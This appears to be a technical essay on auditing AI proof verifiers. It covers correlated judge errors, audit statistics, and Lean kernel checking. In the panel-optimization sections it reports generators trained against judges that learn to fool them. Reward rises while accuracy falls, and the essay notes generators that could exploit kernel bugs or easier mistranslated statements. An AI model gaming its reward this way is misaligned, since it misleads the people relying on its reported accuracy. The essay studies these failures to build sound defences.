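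These findings are compatible because they use different measures. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both are wrong on 30 of them. At least one model is wrong on 170 questions, so the overlap is 30/170, or 18%. Independent models would share only 10 errors on average, so the correlation is positive, about 0.22. If the models give the same wrong answer to 18 of the 30 questions, they agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. The same two models can therefore make mostly different errors, share more errors than chance would produce, and usually give the same wrong answer when both fail.

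By the same arithmetic, the low overlaps that Peng and colleagues report are above chance. The three models' error rates were roughly 7% on research reports and 13% on coding. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that either model makes, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on coding. The reported overlaps correspond to correlations between 0.2 and 0.25. These are still lower than the 0.39 in Kohli's experiment, where the models were wrong about a third of the time and that correlation implies an overlap of about 42%.

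The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and models that share a reasonable minority reading of a sentence all count as wrong. But even on the clearest items, where at least 80% of annotators agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering slightly reduced the panel's value, to 1.9 votes.

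In the invented example, the second model catches 70 of the first's 100 mistakes, which would be very useful for filtering proofs. A developer who treats agreement between the two as proof of correctness still accepts the other 30 mistakes.

### Why a different model family may not help

One way to seek more independent judgments is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models from five families. They measured how often two judges both accept a false claim, which depends on each judge's own error rate and on the correlation described earlier. Most of their results concern probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

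With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so model family was a poor predictor of which pairs would work well.

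In Kohli's panel, too, the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. In NVIDIA's audit, RL and SFT are closely related, but each accepts few wrong proofs, so they would rarely both accept one even if their errors were moderately correlated. A lenient judge from another company could easily have accepted more of SFT's wrong proofs than RL did.

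Correlations between pairs also leave out something important about larger panels. Suppose three judges examine 100 wrong proofs in four groups of 25:

- In one case, all three accept the first group, and each of the other groups fools a different single judge.
- In another, nobody accepts the first group, and each of the other groups fools a different pair of judges.

In both cases every judge accepts 50 wrong proofs, every pair accepts 25 in common, and every pairwise correlation is zero. But a panel that requires unanimity passes 25 wrong proofs in the first case and none in the second.

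*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model missed the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would also make every model appear wrong. The higher observed rate is still worrying because requiring a panel to be unanimous doesn't catch errors that all its members share.

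### Panels under optimization

All these measurements apply to a fixed set of work. Training against a panel, or searching for work that it scores highly, changes which mistakes appear in the work it judges.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school word problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, so the model got most problems wrong. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

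A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had to agree unanimously gave limited protection. Before the generator was trained, the panel accepted about 44% of the wrong answers. Afterward it accepted 65% on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest increase. The generator was not trained to fool Llama or Gemma, but many answers that became more convincing to Qwen also became more convincing to them.

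Using the panel as the training reward raised its false-accept rate from 41% to 73%, and raised that of a larger Qwen judge, which had no part in the training, from 56% to 85%. With three judges, the generator can't rely on the quirks of one. It has to find answers that all three accept, and a fourth judge is likely to accept those too.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which some wrong answers look more plausible than others, and every judge is more likely to accept the more plausible ones. If each of three judges accepts a wrong answer half the time and they decide independently, a unanimous panel passes it 12.5% of the time. Once training has made the answer plausible enough for each judge to accept it 90% of the time, the panel passes it 73% of the time. The same problem affects a majority vote and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer,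 including MiniMax's practice of taking the lowest of several scores.

The argument fails if some judge can detect errors however plausible the text is. Zhou came close to this by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the trained generator's wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute. When a judge's independent solutions supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

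This works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is easy to compare. In a programming test, a judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse with the new method. It also doesn't replace checking a proof. A judge that works out for itself that n = 1 is the only n dividing 2ⁿ − 1 has confirmed the flawed proof's answer but not its argument.

The size of the problem also depends on the generator, because a judge can't overstate a generator's accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 percentage points after training, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Panels can therefore overstate accuracy most on problems at the limit of the generator's ability, where a reliable verdict would be most useful.

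Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove the danger. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run that averaged scores from four evaluator models, including the generator itself. The average gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, and accuracy on word problems improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

### Doubts that a panel shares

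Shared false rejects can spread in the same way. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a language model judging the answers. Among the 750 training questions, one model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. When asked new questions after training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, though it still answered questions about present-day states.

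The twelve verdicts caused most of this. When the researchers copied another strict judge's rejections but accepted all twelve answers, the model refused to answer 31% of the new questions about former-state capitals, compared with 97% when they rejected all twelve. With "I don't know" blocked, it usually gave the right capital, so it had not forgotten the answers.

Adding judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. On one dataset with four judges, when one of them rejected a correct answer, two or more of the others did the same 76–88% of the time. When five judges voted under an equally strict setting, the majority turned down ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before training.

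When a judge rewarded an individual wrong answer, the model usually learned it for that question only. A panel used for training can therefore tolerate many unrelated mistakes, but its members must not share errors about recognizable kinds of work. For example, if a strict panel of proof verifiers wrongly rejected proofs that use an unfamiliar method, it could teach the generator to avoid such proofs.

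### Searching with several judges

A panel can do better when it only has to choose among a limited number of candidates. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 word problems. Selecting the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge did on average, and the panel overrated the chosen answers less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not detectably better than the plain average. The generator was very weak, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates, so the gain may differ in size for stronger systems.

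More searching uses up this advantage. If the judges' errors are not too extreme, the expected amount by which the average overrates the chosen answer is at most

√(2σ² × log K / n)

apart from any constant leniency. Here σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, K is the number of candidates, and n is the number of effective votes. With Kohli's average correlation, five judges are worth 1.95 votes. The limit for five judges and about 860 candidates is then the same as for one judge and 32 candidates. NVIDIA's search can produce up to 1,728 candidates per problem. Its unanimity rule differs from an average, so the formula doesn't predict its error rate, but a long search also gives that rule more chances to meet a proof that fools everyone.

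NVIDIA's audit comes from a search of this kind. It doesn't show what would happen if the company trained its next generator on the panel's verdicts. The results with Zhou's panel make it unsafe to assume that the false-accept rate would stay near 1%.

### What agreement can't reveal

Disagreement among judges can reveal that at least one is wrong, but an error they all share causes no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify such an error, which parallels Li and Cai's result about teachers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether tricks that fool one judge on a panel also fool the others, and how good the resulting work is, in addition to how often the judges agree.

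Some errors that two judges share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give both judges a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on how often both judges accept a false claim.

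The same idea could work on proofs that reach incompatible answers to one problem, which a long search often produces. If a panel accepts one proof that the minimum is 4048 and another that it is 2112, it has made at least one false accept.

The method misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are as consistent with each other as correct ones. In three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions alone showed only that at least 2–11% were false. Judges trained to be consistent contradict themselves less often, so the method finds even fewer of their shared errors.

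## How can a verifier be tested against evidence its reward did not produce?

The most direct test is an audit in which experts grade proofs that the training reward accepted. If the verifier rejects many of the wrong ones, it adds something to the reward. Anyone who can run the generator, the reward and the verifier can carry out such an audit:

1. Have the final trained generator attempt problems that neither it nor the verifier saw in training. Score its proofs with the training reward and keep the ones the reward accepts.
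2. Draw a random sample of these, ideally with no more than one proof per problem.
3. Give the sample to at least two experts, who work separately and see only the problems and proofs, without scores, verdicts or rubrics. Mix in some proofs that the reward rejected, so that the experts can't assume every proof has already passed, and leave these out of the count.
4. Ask each expert whether the proof is correct and, if not, which error invalidates it.
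5. Run the verifier on the same proofs, with the prompt, number of judgments and passing score it will have in use, and compare the verdicts.

Suppose the sample contains 200 accepted proofs, and a proof counts as wrong if either expert finds an error that invalidates it. The results might look like this:

| Experts' finding | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (140 proofs) | 126 | 14 |
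| Wrong (60 proofs) | 15 | 45 |

An exact copy of the reward would have accepted all 200 proofs, including the 60 wrong ones. The verifier rejects 45 of those 60, so D, the decisive measure defined earlier, is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The verifier also keeps 90% of the correct proofs. Among accepted proofs, the share that are correct rises from 70% to 89%.

The audit needs all four counts because simple agreement is not very informative for proofs that have already passed one check. Two graders who each accept 90% of such proofs for unrelated reasons will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa will be zero. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that model auditors accepted most of a set of already certified solutions with a kappa near zero, and warns that this does not establish a general ability to audit proofs.

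Experts who know that a proof received full marks may search less hard for an error. Hiding the rubric also matters, because experts who check scores against it can catch a judge that misapplies it, but not a fault in the rubric itself. The audit for *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, had this limitation. Auditors reviewed 50 proofs, five chosen at random from each of ten models, and checked whether the automatic judge's scores fit the problem, the reference solution where there was one, and the grading guidelines. MiniMax's check of 30 perfect-scoring proofs had the same limitation.

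### Why proofs from an earlier model are not enough

Developers often report a verifier's accuracy on proofs from an earlier model, because somebody has already labeled them. But training changes which errors occur.

Suppose an early generator writes 100 wrong proofs. Eighty contain algebra mistakes, which the reward always catches, and 20 skip a hard case with "the rest is similar", which it always misses. A verifier that copies the reward rejects 80% of these wrong proofs. During training, proofs with algebra mistakes get no reward and become rare, while proofs that skip the hard case get full reward and become common. If the proportions reverse, the same verifier rejects only 20% of the wrong proofs.

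At both stages, the verifier rejects none of the wrong proofs that the reward accepts. Its 80% on the old proofs came entirely from errors the reward already caught. The audit must therefore use the final generator and only proofs that the reward accepted, and the developer should repeat it after any further training. If the verifier will judge the winners of a long search, the sample should consist of such winners, because the search also selects for the verifier's errors.

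### How many proofs do the experts have to grade?

Suppose the experts grade n randomly chosen proofs that the verifier accepted and find nothing wrong. If a fraction q of all such proofs are wrong, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which the probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Accepted proofs graded, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the share that are wrong |
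|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a perfect record on twelve proofs, the number in two olympiads, is consistent with an error rate above one in five. For larger samples with no errors, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound on the error rate. A single wrong proof among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the experts would need to grade about 470 proofs, with only one wrong, to bring it back to 1%.

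The same formula applies to D, except that n counts only wrong proofs. The verifier must reject 59 out of 59 false accepts to show with 95% confidence that it rejects at least 95% of the reward's false accepts. To find 59 wrong proofs, the experts have to grade about 120 accepted proofs if half are wrong, but about 1,200 if only 5% are wrong. D is therefore hardest to measure when the reward is good, though it also matters less then because most accepted proofs are already correct.

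These bounds assume independent proofs. If the 300 proofs are 30 attempts at each of ten problems, the generator may repeat the same mistake in many of them. If attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 proofs are equivalent to about 31 independent ones by the formula for correlated judges, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 9%.

Experts can grade some groups of proofs at a higher rate than others, as long as the developer corrects for the difference. Suppose the reward accepts 1,000 proofs, of which the verifier accepts 900 and rejects 100. The experts grade 200 of the 900 and find 10 wrong, then grade 50 of the 100 and find 40 wrong. Scaling up to the full groups gives an estimated 45 wrong proofs accepted and 80 rejected. The verifier therefore rejects 80 of 125 wrong proofs, so D is 64%. Counting only the graded proofs would give 40/50, or 80%, which is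 too high because the experts graded a larger share of the rejected group.

### How many expert labels can a verifier save?

A cheaper plan is to have the verifier grade thousands of proofs and use experts only to correct its average. The corrected estimate of the generator's true success rate is

(average verifier score on many proofs) + (average of expert score minus verifier score on a few)

For example, suppose the verifier passes 80% of 10,000 proofs, and experts grade 200 of them. If the verifier's pass rate on those 200 is 12 points higher than the experts', the estimate of the experts' pass rate on all 10,000 is 68%. This estimate is unbiased however lenient the verifier is, provided the 200 are a random sample.

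The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the verifier's verdicts and the truth. With the best weighting of the two sources, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, however many verdicts the verifier supplies. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that ρ² can't exceed ½ when the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels. A study that would need 300 of them without a judge still needs at least 150.

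A verifier that is right 95% of the time may still save no expert labels. Suppose a generator gets 950 of 1,000 proofs right and the verifier misjudges 50 of the 1,000. At best, the verifier rejects all 50 wrong proofs and 50 correct ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, is about 0.47, and each expert label is worth 1.9 labels used without the verifier. At worst, the verifier accepts every proof, including the 50 wrong ones, so ρ is zero and it saves nothing.

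The theorem assumes that the expert-graded proofs are a uniform random sample, that scores are yes or no, and that the estimate is unbiased without any prior knowledge of how the judge errs. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for this type of estimator. The most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

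That last assumption often fails on hard problems, where most proofs are wrong and a strict verifier can easily be right more often than the generator. If 30% of the proofs are correct and the verifier misjudges 10% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the limit is about 2.5. But an audit covers only proofs that the reward accepted, and an exact copy of the reward accepts all of them, so its verdicts save no expert labels. In the earlier example, where 79% of the accepted proofs were correct, an independent verifier with the same 10% error rates could cut the number of expert labels by slightly more than half.

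Dorner and colleagues also calculated how much a judge model could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed for multiple-choice questions and chat responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. Sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely reduced the number by more than a factor of two either.

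A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 5 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can rank the worse model higher unless their true scores differ by more than 10 points.

### What existing labels can test

A collection of proofs that experts have already graded can expose a poor verifier before anyone pays for an audit. The most useful collections record the reason for each verdict as well as the verdict. VerifierBench, from Kong and colleagues, contains 888 proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake, which is often trivial. They separated recoverable errors from fatal ones, recorded where the first fatal error occurred, and suggested corrections.

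When a rejection counted only if its explanation matched the experts', the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the eleven model configurations tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a member of the jury in NVIDIA's audit, rejected 49% of the invalid proofs, and 39% for a sound reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall result, accepting 78% of the valid proofs and rejecting 56% of the invalid ones for a sound reason.

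Kong and colleagues' selection of proofs leaves a gap in the test. They had a 35-billion-parameter model judge each candidate several times, then kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied and dropped those it judged trivially. This filter saves expert time by removing easy cases, but it probably also removed any wrong proof that the model accepted every time, and such errors are the most dangerous in a verifier. The proofs also come from a mixture of models, none of them trained against the verifier that a developer might want to test.

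*Hard2Verify*, the benchmark mentioned earlier for comparing solving and judging, has labels for individual steps. It contains 200 proofs by frontier models of 80 olympiad and Putnam-level problems, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Suppose human annotators mark steps 4 and 7 of a proof as wrong and a verifier flags steps 4 and 9. The verifier is right to reject the proof, but it has found only half the errors (a recall of 50%), and only half its flags are justified (a precision of 50%). Step labels therefore show when a verifier correctly rejects a proof for the wrong reasons, without needing another model to compare explanations.

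However, the labels don't show how serious an error is. A proof counts as incorrect if any step is wrong, so a slip in notation has the same effect as a false lemma. A missing case is also hard to label because the proof has no step for it. At best, annotators can mark the later step that depends on it.

#### Errors that authors disclosed

Olympiad proofs are short, and a verifier that handles them well may fail on a long research paper. To test this, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed and corrected. These are natural mistakes, often subtle enough that the papers' authors missed them at first. Barkallah and colleagues also used referee reports on AI attempts at research problems to build a smaller set of 16 proofs with 24 errors.

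Testing a verifier on these papers measures the share of disclosed errors it finds, but not its rate of false alarms, because a flag that matches no disclosed error may still be right. The test also can't measure how often the verifier accepts a sound paper, since every paper in the set contains an error. The verifier's training data may also include the corrected versions.

Disclosed errors are probably an unusual sample too. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that mathematicians rarely correct published mistakes in public, and that corrections tend to circulate informally. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers and confirmed errors in all five that it flagged, including one in a proof from the mathematician's own 2023 paper. The flags were accurate, but this doesn't show how many errors the AI missed in the papers it passed.

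#### Errors that researchers planted

Planting an error in a correct proof avoids some of these problems, because the tester knows what is wrong and where. The tester can also run the verifier on both the correct and the flawed version of the same proof. Ospanov and colleagues built their 48 flawed solutions this way. For each, they drew a target mark at random, chose deductions from the marking scheme that would produce it, and inserted subtle errors to match.

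Errors chosen from a marking scheme can't reveal what the scheme leaves out, though, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *VeriLoop* (2026), a study of auditing for automated research, every language-model auditor caught all five planted defects in every repeat, but one auditor missed one of the two natural defects, a wrong denominator, in all six repeats. Seven defects are far too few to estimate a difference in detection rates, and they were in research code and results rather than proofs.

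A developer can make planted errors more relevant by putting them in correct proofs from the final generator. But the planted errors are still limited to those a person or a model came up with, and the generator may have learned to make others during training.

### Which proofs should the experts read first?

A filter can save expert time when correct proofs are rare and experts will make the final decision. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, design a verifier meant to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping false rejects below a fixed limit, such as 5%. MiniMax and NVIDIA put avoiding false accepts first, but false rejects matter more here because an expert will catch a false accept, while nobody will recheck a correct proof that the filter rejects.

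Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, T the share of wrong proofs that the filter rejects, and m its false-reject rate. The average number of proofs that experts read for each correct one they find is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / [p(1 − m)]

If 5% of proofs are correct and there is no filter, experts read an average of 20 proofs for each correct one. A filter that rejects 5% of the correct proofs lowers this to 13 if it also rejects 40% of the wrong ones, and to 5 if it rejects 80% of them.

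Nie and colleagues split verification into two tasks because they expected confirming a particular error to be easier than finding one. A proposer examines the whole proof, then repeatedly divides it and examines each part with the full proof still in view, listing as many possible errors as it can. A validator then judges several times whether each proposed error is not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the filter rejects proofs that score above a chosen threshold.

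The table shows the share of wrong proofs rejected when the filter could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. All methods used GPT-OSS-120B, and the comparison method took repeated votes on the whole proof.

| Test set | Repeated votes | Two-stage filter | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Putnam problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research-level problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

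On average, the two-stage filter left experts with 46% fewer wrong proofs to read than repeated voting did, and training the validator increased that reduction to 57%. Taking more votes didn't close the gap, because voting eventually stopped improving.

The researchers chose each threshold using labels from the test data, so a developer would need to find the right threshold to get these figures. With a threshold chosen on another set of problems, the filter might discard more than 5% of the correct proofs. The validator's training labels also came from an untrained copy of the model rather than from experts. The copy had access to a reference solution and judged each proposed error in the wrong proofs five times, and an error was labeled serious if at least three of those judgments found it serious. The reference solution is outside evidence, but an error that the model can't recognize even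 with the solution doesn't become a positive example.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which three AI systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and one based on GPT-6 Astra, found no error in a number theory paper in a total of 12 rounds of review. The two-stage filter, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. Liu helped develop the filter, and a collection of its successes doesn't show how often it fails.

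If experts audit only the proofs that a filter of this type passes, nobody learns how many correct proofs it rejects. The developer should also send the experts a random sample of the rejected proofs and scale up the counts as described above.

### Dividing a proof into blocks

An expert who receives a 40-page proof and a verdict of "wrong" still has to do most of the checking. Barkallah and colleagues use a language model to rewrite a proof as a series of blocks, a method they call pseudo-formalization. Each block gives its premises, its conclusion, an argument in ordinary language, and the earlier results it uses. No block may depend on itself through a chain of others, so the format rules out circular arguments.

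The same model then checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. Before using a result, the block must establish that result's premises. A final step discards trivial complaints and combines the rest into a verdict. The process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one example, based on a problem from the 2024 IMO, an early lemma establishes that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later block uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader could easily miss this change in a long proof, but here the premise and its misuse appear side by side, so an expert can confirm the error by reading two statements.

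With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both the block method and an ordinary whole-proof judge found around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. On the 100 research papers, it also found considerably more of the disclosed errors. Barkallah and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the blocks staying short even in long papers, because models judge less reliably when they consider a lot of text at once.

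The model that rewrites a proof may also correct its errors, as in MiniMax's grader. To reduce this risk, the researchers have the model compare the rewrite with the original and fix any differences. But the same model makes this comparison, so an expert who relies on a block should also check that it matches the original passage.

### Letting experts revise the grading rules

Experts who find a false accept can do more than correct one label. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes A0, a system for auditing the security proofs of cryptographic methods. A crash can confirm a software vulnerability that an AI agent reports, but deciding whether a claimed flaw in a security proof is real takes expert reasoning about assumptions and probability bounds.

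A0 therefore keeps its reward rules in three documents, which the researchers call books. An audit playbook guides the search for flaws, an answerbook lists the known flaws in each case, and a grading playbook sets out how much credit a finding earns. When the books don't cover a case properly, experts decide the case and revise the books. Each revision gets a version number, so a developer can tell which rules produced a given score.

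This lets the experts make repairs like the one suggested earlier for the path-counting rubric, and each new rule applies to every later proof.

An answerbook can list only flaws that someone has already found. In *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (2026), Mohnblatt describes how a language model found a bug in a cryptography paper that human readers had missed. A grader that gave credit only for listed flaws would have marked that finding as a false alarm. A0's procedure for unresolved cases is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the finding reaches an expert.

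Once a developer has used experts' decisions to revise the reward rules, the generator and verifier can learn from those decisions, so good performance on the same cases no longer shows how the verifier handles errors the experts haven't seen. The developer therefore needs two sets of expert-graded proofs, one for revising the rules and another, kept out of training, for the audit. If the developer uses the audit results to revise the rules again, the next audit needs new proofs.

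### When experts disagree

Two experts may agree that a step needs more explanation and still disagree about whether the proof is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating expert labels as measurements instead of merging them into a single "ground truth". It also notes that even five experts who agree may share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject.

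Suppose that in the audit of 200 proofs, both experts found an invalidating error in 40 of the 60 wrong proofs, and only one expert did in the other 20. If the verifier rejected 36 of the 40 and 9 of the 20, D is 90% for the undisputed errors and 75% when the disputed ones are included. Reporting both figures is more informative because it shows that many of the errors the verifier missed were ones the experts also disagreed on.

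A developer may also want to limit how many proofs need a second expert. In *ProofLoom* (2026), a project that translates research on optimization into Lean, one human and one language model separately rate each result on a scale from 1 to 7, and a second human reviews only the cases where they differ. This would be a poor way to label proofs for an audit if the language model were the verifier under test. An error that the first expert and the verifier both miss is never reviewed, and when they disagree, the second expert may side with the verifier. The procedure can therefore only raise the verifier's agreement with the experts. If the second expert also reviewed a random sample of the agreed cases, the developer could estimate how many errors the first expert and the verifier had both missed.

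### When proofs are too hard to grade

If two experts each graded the same 300 olympiad-level proofs at an hour per proof, the grading would take 600 hours in total. Research proofs can take much longer, and very few people may be qualified to read them. Liu reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, three had been withdrawn because of a sign error and 14 had been revised.

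Leaving out the proofs that experts can't settle can make a verifier look more reliable than it is. Suppose the experts find no errors in 285 of 300 accepted proofs and run out of time on the other 15. Leaving those out gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of wrong proofs, but if all 15 are wrong, the share in the sample is already 5%. The unsettled proofs are also likely to be the longest and most unusual, where a verifier is most likely to fail. A report should either add a second calculation that counts them as wrong or limit its conclusion to the kinds of proof the experts could grade.

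## What does a formal proof checker settle?

The audits in the previous section depend on experts, who are scarce and slow. A formal proof checker such as Lean can replace them for one part of their work without relying on a trained model. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel is not trained on rewards or labels, so its rules stay the same however long a generator trains on its verdicts.

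### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. The type of 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the type of the submitted expression and compares it with the theorem's statement. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or one of Lean's own tools produced the expression. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel must reject bad expressions on its own, because a cheat can bypass all the software that runs before the kernel.

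The flawed proof that n = 1 is the only positive n dividing 2ⁿ − 1 starts with a correct argument for primes. In Lean, the result of that argument is

```
theorem prime_case (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : ¬ p ∣ 2 ^ p - 1
```

The theorem takes a number p and a proof hp that p is prime, and concludes that p does not divide 2ᵖ − 1. The flawed proof extends this to any other n > 1 on the grounds that n has a prime factor, so "the same argument applies". Applying the theorem to n itself requires a proof that n is prime, and for n = 21 there is none. Applying it to the prime factor 7 shows only that 7 does not divide 2⁷ − 1. The argument requires a fact about 2²¹ − 1, so the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

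A learned verifier that can supply an argument missing from a proof may do so without flagging the gap, and a second verifier may make the same error. The proof checker's kernel uses only what the proof contains, so it can't fill the gap. If the kernel works correctly, checking the proof with it rules out a shared error about whether the steps follow.

### Can the kernel be wrong?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N with 3N + 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, which De Moura attributes to a missing check on one kind of data-type definition. An outdated version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug.

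In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

Lean now also comes with con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not bugs in the compiler that built it. The con-ron kernel, a version written in another programming language, guards against those bugs.

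A kernel bug is a systematic error, and a generator trained on the kernel's verdicts could learn to exploit it. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. A kernel bug is much easier to repair than a trained judge's blind spot, because developers can correct the faulty code and recheck every earlier proof.

### When the formal statement is wrong

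Lean's kernel establishes that a proof proves its formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can't establish whether that statement is the intended one.

Small mistakes are easy to make when formalizing a statement. The divisibility problem might be written as "for every natural number n, if n divides 2ⁿ − 1, then n = 1". This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0 divides 2⁰ − 1 = 0. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fails when all three numbers are 0. Such mistakes waste effort but rarely deceive anyone, because a false statement has no proof.

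A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In essence, it works like this:

1. For an even number n, the conjecture asks for primes p and q with p + q = n.
2. The altered version asks for (p + q) − n = 0, which means the same for ordinary integers.
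3. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 = 0.
4. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 upward.

All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary integer arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equaled the target only at n = 6. The proof is valid but proves the wrong statement, so a seventh kernel check would not have helped.

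Training on the kernel's verdicts would favor mistranslations that make a problem easier, because the generator earns the reward more often on those. It seldom earns the reward when a mistranslation makes the problem false or harder.

### The ProofGate audit

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checked the published Lean files of three AI provers. On the benchmark examined, Goedel-Prover-V2's files contained only the problem statements, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of each proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had published 438 and 197 proofs, respectively. All 635 passed the kernel audit, and none used `sorry`. Eleven of Kimina's proofs used `native_decide`, which runs compiled code, so a reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

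The researchers also estimated how often the formal statement failed to match the original problem. They used SBERT, a language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and counted a formal statement as a mismatch if it scored as too dissimilar from the problem. The mismatch rate was 15.2% on DeepSeek's part of the test set of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. This is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that experts found for another project, ReForm.

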